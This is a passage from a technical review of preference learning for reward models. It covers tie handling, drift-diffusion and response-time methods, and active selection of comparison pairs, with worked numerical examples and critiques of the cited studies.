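Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024), in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, work out what happens if developers ignore ties. They assume that people follow the Rao–Kupper model and pick at random when the form has no tie option. A Bradley–Terry model then learns

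gap + log((2θ + (1 + θ²) · e^(−gap)) / (1 + θ² + 2θ · e^(−gap))),

which is closer to zero than any true gap other than zero. If the true gap is 1, it learns 0.90 at a threshold of 2 and 0.58 at a threshold of 5.

This depends heavily on people picking at random when they would have called a tie. If they instead pick whichever item seems slightly better, annotators overall choose A with probability σ(gap), and the Bradley–Terry model learns the true gap. The kidney pilot suggests that many undecided people do lean toward one item. If so, correcting for random picks would exaggerate the gaps.

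#### Training with different shares of ties

Liu, Ge and Zhu had no human tie labels, so they used two language models to find ties in HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of more than 160,000 pairs. They trained one model with ordinary DPO and another with the Rao–Kupper version, on mixtures with different shares of ties. The Rao–Kupper model won more often as the share of ties rose, and it clearly beat ordinary DPO when every pair was a tie.

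In that last result, the tie-aware model probably stayed where it started rather than learning well from ties alone. A model trained with DPO normally starts as a copy of the reference model, so its implicit gap on every pair is already 0, which is the target for a tie. The tie-aware model therefore had almost nothing to learn, whereas ordinary DPO learned from the original winners of pairs that had no clear winner, and got worse.

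In *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024) use a simpler method that gives each tie a soft label of 0.5. They trained two small reward models, based on Llama and Gemma, on 32,768 pairs labelled by a much larger reward model, and varied the share of ties. The cross-entropy loss in the table penalises wrong probabilities, and a model that always predicts 50% has a loss of 0.69.

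| Share of ties | Accuracy, Llama | Accuracy, Gemma | Loss, Llama | Loss, Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 92.2% | 93.6% | 1.04 | 6.48 |
| 25% | 93.4% | 94.7% | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| 50% | 93.4% | 95.3% | 0.42 | 0.58 |
| 75% | 92.7% | 95.2% | 0.53 | 0.61 |
| 100% | 34.3% | 48.1% | 0.69 | 0.69 |

When trained only on ties, the models gave every answer the same reward, which fits such data perfectly, as their loss of 0.69 shows. With 25% to 75% ties, accuracy rose by at most two points, and accuracy on RewardBench showed no consistent trend. The loss improved much more. Without ties, both models were so overconfident that their loss was worse than if they had always predicted 50%, so ties apparently helped mainly by making the models less confident.

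In another experiment, the same researchers let the labels include ties wherever the large reward model was unsure. RewardBench accuracy rose from 76.7% to 80.2% for Llama and from 82.4% to 85.8% for Gemma. Suppose the large model gives A an 80% chance of being preferred. With two-way labels, the label is A 80% of the time. With three-way labels, it is A 60% of the time and a tie 40% of the time. Counting a tie as half a win for A, the average is the same, but the variance falls from 0.16 to 0.06.

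The method assumes that adding a tie button to the form doesn't change the average of human labels. In the kidney pilot, the average was 77% with the coin and 83% without it, so the assumption didn't hold. Artificial labels satisfy the assumption by design, so these experiments can't show how much human ties would help.

Liu, Pan and colleagues also argue that reward models don't need the Rao–Kupper model, because developers want good rewards, not the probability of a tie. A soft label needs no threshold and extends easily to five or more levels. This is a fair point about training, since both methods pull the gap of a tied pair towards 0. The threshold is useful when researchers want to know how people use the tie button.

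### Where annotators draw the line

If everyone used the same threshold for calling a tie on every prompt, ties could help determine the noise scale, which choices alone can't do. With the threshold fixed at ±0.69, equal items tie 33% of the time at noise scale 1 but only 17% at noise scale 2. Critics of tie buttons doubt that annotators share a threshold.

*Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (Casu, Battiato and Cavallaro, 2026) provides some evidence for that doubt. Six volunteers compared 120 pairs of AI answers, and the researchers left out one who agreed less with the rest. The other five called ties on 23% of items. In 63% of the pairs on which annotators disagreed, one called a tie and another picked a side. When two annotators both picked a side, they agreed well, with an average kappa of 0.68. AI models also seem to differ in how often they call ties. Of the two language models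 that Liu, Ge and Zhu used on HH-RLHF, one found 847 ties and the other found 3,553.

The 63% figure doesn't prove that the annotators' thresholds differed, though. Suppose two people share a threshold of 2 and judge equal items, so that each answer has probability one third. They disagree two thirds of the time, and in two thirds of those cases one calls a tie and the other picks a winner. Random variation in people's answers could therefore produce a figure like 63%. Casu and colleagues didn't ask why people called ties. Giving each annotator the same pairs again would show whether that person's threshold stays the same.

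The other objection is that a tie option lets annotators avoid the work of comparing, which is why HelpSteer2 left it off its scale. Suppose the true gap is 2 and the threshold is 2, but annotators call a tie 30% of the time without reading. A Rao–Kupper model fitted to that pair estimates a gap of 1.64 and a threshold of 4.2. In Davidson's model, the same behavior would raise ν without changing the gap, because it removes wins from both sides in equal proportion. Removing the tie option doesn't make annotators read more carefully, and a lazy annotator who picks a random winner is harder to spot.

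Researchers could offer a tie option and then ask annotators who choose it which item they would pick if they had to. Liu, Ge and Zhu describe this two-step procedure in their theory and assume that the second answers are random. Collecting those answers from real annotators would test the assumption and would require one extra click for each tied pair.

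## Response time as a sign of how close the choice was

Software can time every choice without asking annotators anything more, whereas a tie button works only when they decide to press it. *Time Will Tell* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer, 2018) reviews many experiments in which people answered faster when one option was clearly better. The pattern holds for questions with right answers, such as which of two numbers is larger, and for matters of taste, such as favourite colours. Estimating the utility gap from a response time requires a model of how people decide. Most researchers use the drift-diffusion model, which the psychologist Roger Ratcliff proposed in 1978 in work on memory.

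### How the drift-diffusion model works

In this model, an annotator comparing A with B keeps a running total of evidence. Evidence for A pushes the total up and evidence for B pushes it down.

1. The total starts at 0.
2. It drifts at a rate equal to the utility gap, u(A) − u(B), while random noise jolts it up and down. With unit noise, the jolts over one unit of time have a standard deviation of 1.
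3. There is one barrier at +1 and another at −1. The annotator chooses A if the total reaches the upper barrier first, and B if it reaches the lower one first.
4. The moment of arrival is the response time.

When the gap is small, the total wanders for a long time and often ends up at the wrong barrier. The formulas are

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−2·gap))

mean time = tanh(gap) / gap,

where tanh is an S-shaped curve that runs from −1 to 1. To combine the two, score each choice of A as +1 and each choice of B as −1, and take the average.

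| Gap in A's favour | A chosen | Mean signed choice | Mean time | Signed choice divided by time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 60% | 0.197 | 0.99 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 98% | 0.964 | 0.48 | 2 |

The last column recovers the gap exactly. The total drifts at a rate equal to the gap, so its average value at the moment of choice is the gap times the mean time. The total is always +1 or −1 at that moment, so this average is also the mean signed choice. Dividing the mean signed choice by the mean time therefore gives the gap.

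If researchers ignore the times, they are left with the first formula, which is the Bradley–Terry model with a noise scale of ½. The noise scale depends on where the barriers are. A more cautious annotator, with barriers at ±2, picks the better item 69% of the time at a gap of 0.2, but takes 3.8 units of time instead of 0.99. From choices alone, the gap would seem twice as large. In general, with barriers at ±a, researchers can estimate the gap multiplied by a from choices, and the gap divided by a from signed choice divided by time. The two estimates together determine both the gap and a.

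Response times can also help when noise differs between prompts, because choices alone can't distinguish a difference in noise from a difference in the gap. In the earlier example, annotators chose the better response 73% of the time for both the recipes and the explanations of tenancy law. The recipes might have a gap of 0.5 with unit noise, and the explanations a gap of 2.5 with five times the noise variance. The mean times would be 0.92 and 0.18, and dividing the mean signed choice by the mean time would give the right gap for both, because the argument above doesn't depend on the amount of noise. It does depend on the barriers, so the result is wrong if annotators want more evidence before they judge a legal explanation. This error can't be detected from the choices and times, because multiplying one prompt's gap, barriers and noise standard deviation by the same number changes neither.

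### How much data the times save

Response times help most when the winner is clear. Under the model, a timed comparison gives only 3% more information about the gap than an untimed one when the gap is 0.2. At a gap of 2, it gives as much information as about seven untimed comparisons, and at a gap of 4, nearly 190. When people choose the same item 98% of the time, researchers who record only choices have to wait for rare mistakes to learn how large the gap is, while those who also record response times can use every answer to estimate it.

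*Preference Learning with Response Time* (Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis, 2025) proves a general version of this for rewards that are a weighted sum of an item's features. As the rewards grow, the error of an estimate based only on choices grows exponentially, while the error of one that also uses response times grows only polynomially.

Their method has two stages, because dividing by a mean time is risky when each pair appears only once and a model has to predict that mean. They first fit a rough reward model and a model of response times. They then choose the final gaps to minimise the average of

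(choice − (time − predicted time) × rough gap − gap × predicted time)²,

with the choice scored as +1 or −1. The middle term corrects for bad predictions of the time. Take a pair with a true gap of 2 and a true mean time of 0.48, and suppose the model predicts 0.6. Dividing the mean signed choice by 0.6 would give a gap of 1.61. With the correction and a rough gap of 1.8, the estimate is 1.96.

In a simulation with 2,000 pairs, the choice-only method's mean squared error rose from 13.1 to 20.2 as the barriers moved from ±0.5 to ±2.5, because higher barriers make choices more predictable. The two-stage method's error rose only from 9.3 to 10.1. All the tests by Sawarni and colleagues use simulated times. Even the test based on Pick-a-Pic, a large dataset of human choices between AI-generated images, took its rewards from a scoring model and simulated both choices and times with the drift-diffusion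 model. The tests therefore show how well the method works when its assumptions hold, including the assumption that everyone shares one reward function.

Another assumption is that researchers can subtract the time people spend on anything other than deciding, such as reading. Sawarni and colleagues argue that a small error in this subtraction hardly affects their estimate. However, their correction fixes errors in the predicted time by comparing the prediction with the recorded times, so it can't remove leftover reading time, which is in both. With a true gap of 2, a leftover of 0.05 lowers the estimate to 1.81 and a leftover of 0.1 lowers it to 1.66, so the error in the estimate grows roughly in proportion to the leftover time.

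In *A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data*, Echenique, Fallah and Jordan (2025) use a simpler loss, time × g² / 2 − choice × g, where g is the predicted gap. Averaged over many answers, it is lowest when g equals the mean signed choice divided by the mean time. The loss still works if the evidence starts at a random point instead of 0, as when someone leans one way before reading anything. They prove that the squared error shrinks in proportion to 1/n with n comparisons when utility is a weighted sum of features. They also point out that the error of choice-only estimates can shrink at the same rate, so using response times reduces the error by a constant factor without changing this rate.

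They also tested the method on data from an earlier experiment, in which 100 real people had each made about 141 choices between a smaller sum of money now and ten dollars later. A model trained on 100 of a person's choices mispredicted 6.3% of the rest when it used response times and 7.5% when it didn't, a difference of about one mistake in 80 choices. Using response times also made almost 90% of participants come out as more patient than their choices alone suggested.

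The drift-diffusion model fit the response times themselves less well than it appears to. Echenique and colleagues report that 95% of the times fell within one standard deviation of the predicted mean, but only about 80% would if the model were exactly right. Real times apparently varied less than the model predicts, perhaps because each included a fairly constant delay for reading the offer.

### When annotators want different things

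Suppose 60 annotators prefer A by a gap of 2, and 40 prefer B by a gap of 6. A wins 59% of the votes, although the average gap is 1.2 in B's favour. Dividing the mean signed choice by the mean response time also favours the wrong option, giving a gap of 0.5 in A's favour.

The order in which the votes arrive does help. By time 0.2, B has about 30 votes and A has about 8, because people with strong preferences answer first. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues show that if A is never behind when the votes on a pair are counted from fastest to slowest, A's average utility is at least as high as B's. Their proof assumes only that people answer faster when the gap in utility is larger, and it works for any shape of noise. In the example, A falls behind early, so the test is inconclusive, whereas a researcher who looked only at the final count would choose A. The test needs many answers to the same pair,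 which few preference datasets have.

Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, go further and estimate the average gap itself. Each annotator follows the drift-diffusion model with a personal gap, but all have the same barriers. The method gives every vote a weight that depends on its time. With barriers at ±1, the weights are:

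| Response time | Weight of the vote |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 4.0 |
| 0.5 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 0.16 |
| 2 | Almost 0 |

The average of the weighted votes, counting votes for B as negative, is an unbiased estimate of the average gap for any distribution of annotators' preferences, even if each annotator answers only once and anonymously. Choices alone can't determine the average gap, no matter how many there are. If the barriers are unknown, researchers can estimate them from the fastest answers. Over a very short time, the noise matters far more than the gap, so how soon the first answers arrive depends mostly on how far away the barriers are.

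In simulations, the choice-only estimate stopped improving as data accumulated, while the error of the weighted estimate kept falling. Echenique and colleagues also drew anonymous samples from the data on money now or later and tried to recover the average preference of 98 participants. With 5,000 choices, the estimated trade-off between money and delay was about 3.6 degrees from the target with response times and about 6.5 degrees with choices alone. However, the target came from choices, and the problem had only two weights to estimate.

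This method is very sensitive to fast answers. A careless click at time 0.05 has as much weight as 19 ordinary votes at time 0.5. The method also assumes that everyone has the same barriers, so someone who demands more evidence before answering will seem to care less, and people who are quick by habit will have more influence on the estimate. Echenique and colleagues treat speed as a way to compare how strongly different people feel, which assumes more than that each person answers close questions more slowly.

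### ResponseRank: learning from the order alone

If researchers don't trust the exact response times, they can use just their order. ResponseRank, a method by Kaufmann and colleagues, assumes that when one annotator answers two comparisons at different speeds, the faster answer probably reflects the stronger preference. The method doesn't require an estimate of how much stronger that preference is, or a comparison of speeds between annotators.

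The method sorts comparisons into groups, such as all those by one annotator, and ranks each group from fastest to slowest. It then treats the ranking like a ranking of sushi under the Plackett–Luce model, except that the entries are comparisons and their scores are utility gaps. For a fast answer with gap g₁ and a slow one with gap g₂, each measured in favour of the recorded winner, the probability of the observed order is

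e^g₁ / (e^g₁ + e^g₂ + 1) × e^g₂ / (e^g₂ + 1).

The 1 in each denominator comes from a dummy entry with a gap of 0, which always ranks last. Ranking it last pushes both gaps above zero, so the model learns which item won as well as by how much. If the model gives the fast answer a gap of 1.7 and the slow one 0.5, the probability of the correct ranking is 42%, and it falls to 17% if the two gaps are swapped. With a single comparison in a group, the formula reduces to σ(gap), so comparisons without a recorded time can use the usual Bradley–Terry loss.

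#### Results with simulated times

Kaufmann and colleagues simulated five annotators with very different speeds and trained small neural networks on 50 comparisons. The table shows accuracy on held-out choices, averaged over 100 runs. The annotators never made mistakes in the first column but sometimes did in the other two.

| Training method | No errors | Bradley–Terry choices | Drift-diffusion choices |
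|---|---|---|---|
| Choices only | 77.7% | 76.9% | 76.3% |
| ResponseRank, ranked within each annotator | 82.1% | 80.8% | 77.7% |
| ResponseRank, all annotators ranked together | 73.3% | 71.0% | 69.9% |
| ResponseRank, times shuffled | 69.0% | 67.3% | 67.2% |

ResponseRank matched the choice-only baseline with 61% to 83% of the data, depending on the simulation. It also learned the sizes of the gaps better. The Pearson Distance Correlation, which compares true and predicted gap sizes, rose from 0.53 to 0.68 with Bradley–Terry choices but only from 0.50 to 0.56 with drift-diffusion choices, where the response times were noisier.

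Ranking all annotators' response times together gave worse results than ignoring the times, because people who simply answer quickly are treated as having strong preferences. Another method tested, which predicted the times directly from a formula, did about as well as ResponseRank when everyone was equally fast but worse than the choice-only baseline when speeds differed.

#### Results on MultiPref

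Kaufmann and colleagues used MultiPref to test the method on real annotators. They trained 8-billion-parameter reward models on one randomly chosen judgment per pair, leaving out ties, and ranked the comparisons by different signals. They averaged the RewardBench 2 scores over 30 runs.

| Signal used to rank comparisons | RewardBench 2 score |
|---|---|
| None (Bradley–Terry) | 52.6 |
| Agreement between annotators | 55.6 |
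| Stated strength | 53.2 |
| Random order | 47.7 |
| Response time | 47.2 |

Agreement added 3.0 points and let the model match the baseline with about 30% fewer pairs. However, measuring agreement takes four people, and the baseline learned from only one of them. The extra judgments don't seem to explain the whole gain. When Kaufmann and colleagues gave the Bradley–Terry model the same agreement scores as soft labels, it improved by only 0.5 points, which could easily be chance.

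Stated strength added 0.6 points, which was not statistically significant. With only two labels, "clear" and "slight", a third of the comparisons could not be paired with one that had a different label, so they were treated as ordinary choices in training.

Ranking comparisons by response time worked about as well as ranking them in a random order. On held-out MultiPref pairs, the model trained with response times scored 72.4%, compared with 70.9% for the baseline and 72.2% for the model trained with a random order. The ranking loss apparently reduces overfitting regardless of the order. Kaufmann and colleagues had already reduced the effect of unreliable response times by ranking only two comparisons at once. In a separate test that used agreement instead of response time, they shuffled half of the scores. The model with longer rankings fell below the baseline, while the model with rankings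 of two was affected much less.

#### Results in control tasks

The same researchers tried ResponseRank in four simulated control tasks, using true differences in reward instead of response times. The reward models were slightly more accurate in most settings, but the agents trained on them varied widely. In a swimming task, the average final reward rose from 21 to 168, with a 95% interval of ±202 over five runs. Because the strength signal came from the simulator, these results don't show whether human response times are a useful signal.

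### What else takes time

Kaufmann and colleagues suspect that the extra questions on MultiPref's form caused the poor result. An annotator who found the choice easy may have spent minutes explaining it, and the recorded time would include those minutes. This is plausible, but they had no response times recorded without the extra questions for comparison.

Text length is a measurable confounder. Within one annotator's answers, response time had a correlation of 0.47 with the length of the texts but only −0.08 with agreement between annotators. Also separating the comparisons by length shrank the correlation with agreement to −0.05. Longer texts had slightly lower agreement, so length accounted for part of the weak relationship between time and agreement. Ranking comparisons only against others of similar length made almost no difference to the trained models.

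When tastes differ, agreement between annotators is an imperfect measure of how strongly each person feels. Response speed may therefore still reflect strength of preference, even though it is only weakly related to agreement. But that weak relationship makes speed a poor substitute for agreement, which was the signal that helped.

The time spent deciding can be hard to distinguish from the time spent reading. In the mouse-tracking study by de Langis and colleagues, annotators who disagreed spent only 23 milliseconds longer on each word than those who agreed. Over two answers totaling 400 words, that is about nine seconds in a reading time of more than two minutes, or as much as 30 extra words would add. Ranking each annotator's response times separately removes lasting differences in reading speed between annotators, but not the effects of fatigue, practice or an unfamiliar subject.

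Interruptions affect the methods differently. Suppose the true gap is 2 and one answer in 20 includes a phone call ten times as long as a typical decision. The mean time rises by half, so dividing signed choice by time gives a gap of 1.33. The weighted estimate for mixed populations does better because a very slow vote gets a weight close to zero and effectively drops out. In ResponseRank, a phone call of any length can at worst put one comparison last in its group.

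Kaufmann and colleagues note that people sometimes take longer over options that they value highly but that conflict, so a slow answer doesn't always mean the choice was close. A woman choosing between two jobs may deliberate for days because both matter to her, but a model that infers closeness from response time would treat her choice like one between two similar biscuits.

A form could record when the annotator chooses, before showing the other questions, which would remove the problem suspected in MultiPref. Separating reading time from deciding time is harder, because many annotators will have made up their minds before they finish reading.

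## Choosing which pairs to ask about and how often

Researchers usually have more pairs than annotators have time to judge. Fifty chatbot answers make 1,225 pairs. Choosing pairs well can save many comparisons, but the pairs that are easy to judge are often not the informative ones. Annotators judge quickly and reliably when one item is clearly better, but the learner could have predicted their judgment. Judgments between close items are harder to predict, but annotators are also more likely to waver or guess.

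### How much one answer reveals

Fisher information measures how precisely data can determine an unknown quantity. One Bradley–Terry comparison at noise scale 1 provides Fisher information p(1 − p) about the utility gap, where p is the probability of choosing A. After n comparisons of a pair, the standard error of the estimated gap is about 1 / √(n · p(1 − p)).

| Chance of choosing the better item | Gap | Information per comparison | Comparisons for a standard error of 0.2 |
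|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0.25 | 100 |
| 73% | 1 | 0.197 | 127 |
| 95% | 2.9 | 0.0475 | 526 |
| 99% | 4.6 | 0.0099 | 2,525 |

A comparison where an annotator is equally likely to choose either item gives about as much information as five where the annotator has a 95% chance of choosing one of them. *Reviving The Classics* (Shen, Sun and Ton, 2025) likens an obvious pair to a chess game between a world champion and a beginner, which reveals little about how good either player is.

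But the closest pairs aren't always the best ones to ask about. A reward model learns a weight for each feature of an answer, rather than a separate gap for every pair. Comparing two answers with identical features gives no information about those weights, even though annotators split 50–50. If two answers differ by d on a single feature with weight w, the information about w is d² · p(1 − p), where p is the probability that an annotator chooses the better answer. If w is 1, this is 0.01 at a difference of 0.2, 0.20 at 1, 0.44 at 2.4 and 0.17 at 5. The information is greatest when annotators choose the better answer about 92% of the time.

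With many features, the information becomes a matrix. Shen and colleagues look for the batch of pairs that maximises its determinant, using the current model's predictions for p. This favours pairs with moderate reward gaps and varied feature differences. They compared eight selection rules on two datasets with three language models, and two rules from classical experimental design performed best overall.

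### When annotators tire or guess

These figures assume that annotators try equally hard on every pair. If they instead guess on a share g of the close pairs, the information from a pair at 50% falls from 0.25 to 0.25 · (1 − g)². If they guess half the time, it is 0.0625, not far above the 0.0475 from a pair at 95% that they judge carefully. If they guess more than 56% of the time, the 95% pair is more informative.

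Annotators also take longer to decide close pairs. In the drift-diffusion model with barriers at ±1, a pair at 50% takes about 1.6 times as long to decide as a pair at 95%. The close pair's advantage therefore shrinks from a factor of 5.3 per label to 3.2 per minute of deciding, and it disappears once annotators guess on 44% of close pairs. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), labels for pairs that are too similar may be both noisy and expensive. An "about equal" button would remove some of the guessing.

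Guessing is a reason to ask about clear pairs only if annotators guess mainly on close ones. If they guess 10% of the time on every pair, the information from a pair that would otherwise split votes 50/50 falls by 19%, but the information from a pair that would otherwise split them 95/5 falls by 55%. Estimates from clear pairs depend on the rare votes for the worse item, and many of those votes would be guesses.

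Jayasinghe, Walton and colleagues (2026), in *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model*, simulated the ranking of items such as pupils' essays. At low to moderate noise, asking about the pairs with the most uncertain outcomes worked best. At the highest noise levels, a rule designed to spread the estimates apart relative to their uncertainty gave better rankings. Replacing 30% of the answers with coin flips had little effect at moderate noise. The simulations probably included more comparisons than they needed, since guessing at that rate halves the information from a close pair.

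Choosing pairs based on earlier answers can also make a ranking look more reliable than it is. Suppose early answers divide some essays into a strong and a weak group by chance. If the software then compares essays only within each group, no later answer can reveal that the groups are equally good. Jayasinghe and colleagues, who cite this warning from research on exam marking, choose some pairs at random, which lets them prove that their estimates converge.

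### What uncertain decisions reveal

*Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (Laidlaw and Russell, 2021) proves a related result about people who have to decide without knowing all the facts. In its main example, a doctor decides whether to treat a patient who may be having a heart attack. Let c be the loss from treating someone who isn't having one, and 1 − c the loss from failing to treat someone who is. The expected loss is lowest if the doctor treats whenever the probability of a heart attack is at least c. If a doctor following this rule treats at 20% but not at 10%, c must be between 0.1 and 0.2, so the doctor considers a missed heart attack four to nine times as bad as needless treatment.

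The doctor's decisions reveal c precisely only if some patients have probabilities close to it. To estimate c to within ε with a probability of at least 1 − δ, it is enough to observe

log(2/δ) / (p_c · ε)

decisions, where p_c is roughly the density of cases around the threshold. If patients' probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1, p_c is 1, and 74 decisions are enough to estimate c to within 0.05 with 95% probability. If cases near the threshold are a tenth as common, it takes 738. If the facts are always clear, no number of decisions is enough, because every doctor treats the certain heart attacks and nobody else. Laidlaw and Russell also prove that no method can improve on their formula by more than a constant factor.

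This uncertainty is about the facts of the case. The doctor in the theorem never wavers and may be entirely sure that treating at 15% is right. Similarly, if the tenant choosing between two flats would take the first at a 70% chance that it is quiet but refuse it at 40%, her choices show how much she values quiet. But the theorem assumes that the researcher knows these probabilities, and preference datasets don't normally record them.

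Laidlaw and Russell see only an apparent conflict between this result and robot-learning methods, including the one in *Asking Easy Questions*, that prefer questions people can answer with little uncertainty. They accept that decisions near the threshold are probably the hardest, but point out that nobody can locate the threshold exactly without those decisions. Researchers therefore have to balance ease for the annotator against precision in locating the threshold.

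The trade-off is worst when people never make mistakes. Under Bradley–Terry noise, even a pair where people pick the same option 95% of the time contains some information about the size of the gap, if the assumed noise curve is right. In *Learning Linear Utility Functions From Pairwise Comparison Queries*, Ge, Juba and Vorobeychik (2024) prove that without strong assumptions, a learner that can't choose its pairs may be unable to recover the weights in a person's utility function, even from perfectly consistent answers. For example, if one car in every pair is both cheaper and faster, the choices don't reveal how much speed is worth to the person.

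They also prove that a learner that chooses its own pairs can estimate the weights efficiently, with or without noise. In the doctor example, a researcher who could pick the probabilities and halve the range of possible values of c after each answer would need four cases instead of 74 random ones. But the cases would soon be close to the threshold, where a real doctor would start to waver. When two items are so nearly tied that annotators choose the better one only 50.1% of the time, it takes about 680,000 votes to identify it with 95% reliability.

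### Questions the annotator can answer but the learner can't

People can easily say whether they prefer tea or coffee, but a stranger can't predict their answer, so asking is informative. Information-gain selection is a way to find questions like this.

The method needs a learner that keeps many plausible sets of utilities, as a Gaussian process does. Each set gives its own probability p that the annotator will choose A. The unpredictability of a choice, in bits, is its entropy,

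H(p) = −p · log₂ p − (1 − p) · log₂(1 − p),

which is 1 at 50% and 0 when the outcome is certain. The expected information gain from a question is

H(average p) − average H(p).

The table shows four pairs for a learner with two equally plausible sets of utilities.

| p under one set | p under the other | Average p | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 0 bits |
| 90% | 10% | 50% | 0.53 bits |
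| 95% | 50% | 72.5% | 0.21 bits |
| 95% | 95% | 95% | 0 bits |

A rule that picks the pair whose average is closest to 50% can't distinguish the top two rows. In the top row, the answer would be a coin flip whichever set of utilities was right, so asking would give the learner no information. In the second row, the annotator has a clear preference, but the learner can't yet predict which. The formula subtracts the expected randomness in the annotator's own answers, so it avoids questions whose answers would stay random however accurate the learner's estimates became. Bıyık uses this approach to choose questions for robots, and Shen and colleagues tested a version of it for reward models.

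Such questions eventually run out. Once the estimates are good, the gain from a question is roughly half the variance of the estimated gap times p(1 − p), converted to bits. For a pair with p near 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.2 in the estimated gap, the gain is about 0.007 bits. By then, most pairs whose winner is still unknown are close, and more precision requires asking about them.

The method also depends on the model's noise scale. If annotators answer less consistently than the model assumes, the method will overestimate how informative their answers will be. A model that sets its noise scale from confidence ratings, like the one for vibrations, would have to predict each rating before the question is asked.

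### Asking which item is more doubtful

Researchers can also ask about doubt directly. Cui and Sato (2020), in *Active Classification with Uncertainty Comparison Queries*, consider a learner that must divide items into two classes, such as cars a person likes and cars they dislike. Ordinary comparisons can rank the cars but don't show where liking ends and disliking begins. Cui and Sato add a question about which of two cars the person is less certain about, and use the answers as follows:

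1. Run a knockout tournament with this question to find a small group of cars that the person is least sure about. These cars mark the boundary.
2. Compare each remaining car with the cars in this group, using ordinary preference questions.
3. Label a car "liked" if it wins most of these comparisons and "disliked" if it doesn't.

The first tests of the method used images of digits, clothes and other objects, with simulated annotators who got 40% of both kinds of question wrong. With 35 boundary images, 76% to 82% of the labels were correct, compared to 66% to 69% with ten.

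Cui and Sato then tried the questions on people, using photographs of cars unrelated to the Car dataset. Four users judged all 300 pairs of 25 cars, once for preference and once for certainty, and also rated 150 cars on a five-point scale. For the reported accuracy results for cars, Cui and Sato simulated the comparisons from those ratings. The method did about as well as training on explicit labels, but this doesn't show how well it would have worked with the users' own answers about certainty.

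Users said it was easy to compare how certain they were about two cars when the cars were completely different, or when one fell between like and dislike. They found it hard when the cars looked alike or when they liked both about equally. Asking about certainty doesn't eliminate close pairs, because users can also be about equally unsure of two cars.

In another study, 50 annotators judged which of two handwritten Japanese characters was easier to read. They also rated how hard this was compared with naming the characters, from 1 (easier) to 5 (harder). The average was 2.75, so they found comparing only slightly easier than naming. When both characters were hard to read, the average was 2.84, which Cui and Sato report is not significantly different from 3. One annotator reported choosing at random when neither character was readable. Pairs of one easy and one hard character averaged 2.82,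 but that difference from 3 was significant because these pairs had five times as many ratings.

The method also assumes that people are least sure about items near the boundary. But someone may be unsure about a car only because they know little about it, and such a car would be a poor marker of the boundary.

### New pairs or repeats

If all annotators share the same utilities and the Bradley–Terry model is right, repeating a comparison gives as much information about the gap between two items' utilities as making it the first time. A new pair may still be the better choice because it brings in other items. *Just Sort It!* (Maystre and Grossglauser, 2017) proposes combining repeated and new comparisons by sorting the items several times with Quicksort. Quicksort picks a random item, has annotators compare every other item with it, splits the items into better and worse, and repeats the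 process within each group. A single sort never compares the same pair twice. For 100 items and consistent answers, it needs about 650 of the 4,950 possible comparisons on average.

Repeated sorting automatically concentrates on close pairs. If the answers are consistent, each sort compares every item with its neighbours in the ranking, but has only an 18% chance of comparing two items ten places apart and a 4% chance of comparing two that are 50 places apart. On three datasets, Maystre and Grossglauser found that repeated sorting worked as well as much more complicated selection methods and much better than choosing pairs at random.

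Asking each annotator about the same pair several times matters more when annotators want different things and researchers want to know the average utility. If 60 people weakly prefer one item and 40 strongly prefer the other, a single vote from each person doesn't show which item has the higher average utility. Researchers can learn something about the size of each person's utility gap between the two items from repeated judgments.

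*How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (Aiyer and Shao, 2026) examines how many times each user must compare the same two AI models on the same task to rank the models by average utility, on a scale from 0 to 1. If Δ is the smallest difference between two models' averages, a number of repeats per user and task proportional to log(1/Δ) is both necessary and sufficient. A simpler method needs a number that grows at least as fast as 1/Δ². When Δ is 0.01, log(1/Δ) is 4.6 and 1/Δ² is 10,000, but the proofs don't determine the constants that multiply these figures.

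The simpler method estimates each user's gap by maximum likelihood, caps it at the largest possible value and averages the results. Its errors don't cancel, because the estimate for a user whose true gap is at the cap can be too small but never too large. One of the better methods gives a user who chose A in w out of d comparisons the score

S(w) − S(d − w), where S(k) = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k and S(0) = 0.

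When the true gap and the noise scale are both 1, this score averages 0.46 with one comparison, 0.69 with two, 0.89 with four and 0.98 with eight.

Another method draws a random number of repeats for each user and task. Most users answer once or twice, while a few answer more often, and the method gives these longer records extra weight. In an experiment with simulated users, the average was between 1 and 2.24 comparisons, depending on Δ. Real arenas rarely collect such repeats. Aiyer and Shao note that an early Chatbot Arena dataset had 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three each.

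The theory assumes that a user's repeated answers are independent and that everyone has the same known noise scale. People may remember their first answer and repeat it, which would make a slight preference look strong. Waiting a few days between repeats should reduce this problem, but it won't correct for differences in noise, so someone who answers less consistently will seem to have weaker preferences. The response-time method of Echenique and colleagues has a similar weakness, but it needs only one answer per person.

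### When a confidence rating is worth the time

Asking annotators how sure they are takes time that researchers could use for more comparisons. Suppose all pairs are close, and half the answers have noise scale 1 and half have noise scale 3. Without confidence ratings, each answer has a Fisher information of about 0.111. If researchers can tell from the ratings which answers are noisier, the average rises to 0.139, or 25% more. In this case, a rating is worth collecting if it adds less than a quarter to the time each comparison takes.

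Annotators who spend two minutes reading two chatbot answers could therefore spend up to 30 seconds on a rating. If they look at two photographs for four seconds, the limit is one second, and another comparison is probably a better use of their time.

This calculation is optimistic because it assumes that ratings identify the noisy answers perfectly. It also ignores that judging their own certainty may tire annotators and make their later choices worse. Before adding a rating to every question, researchers could ask for ratings in a random half of a pilot study. They could then measure how much time the ratings add, whether they change the choices, and whether annotators are more likely to repeat the choices they were sure about.
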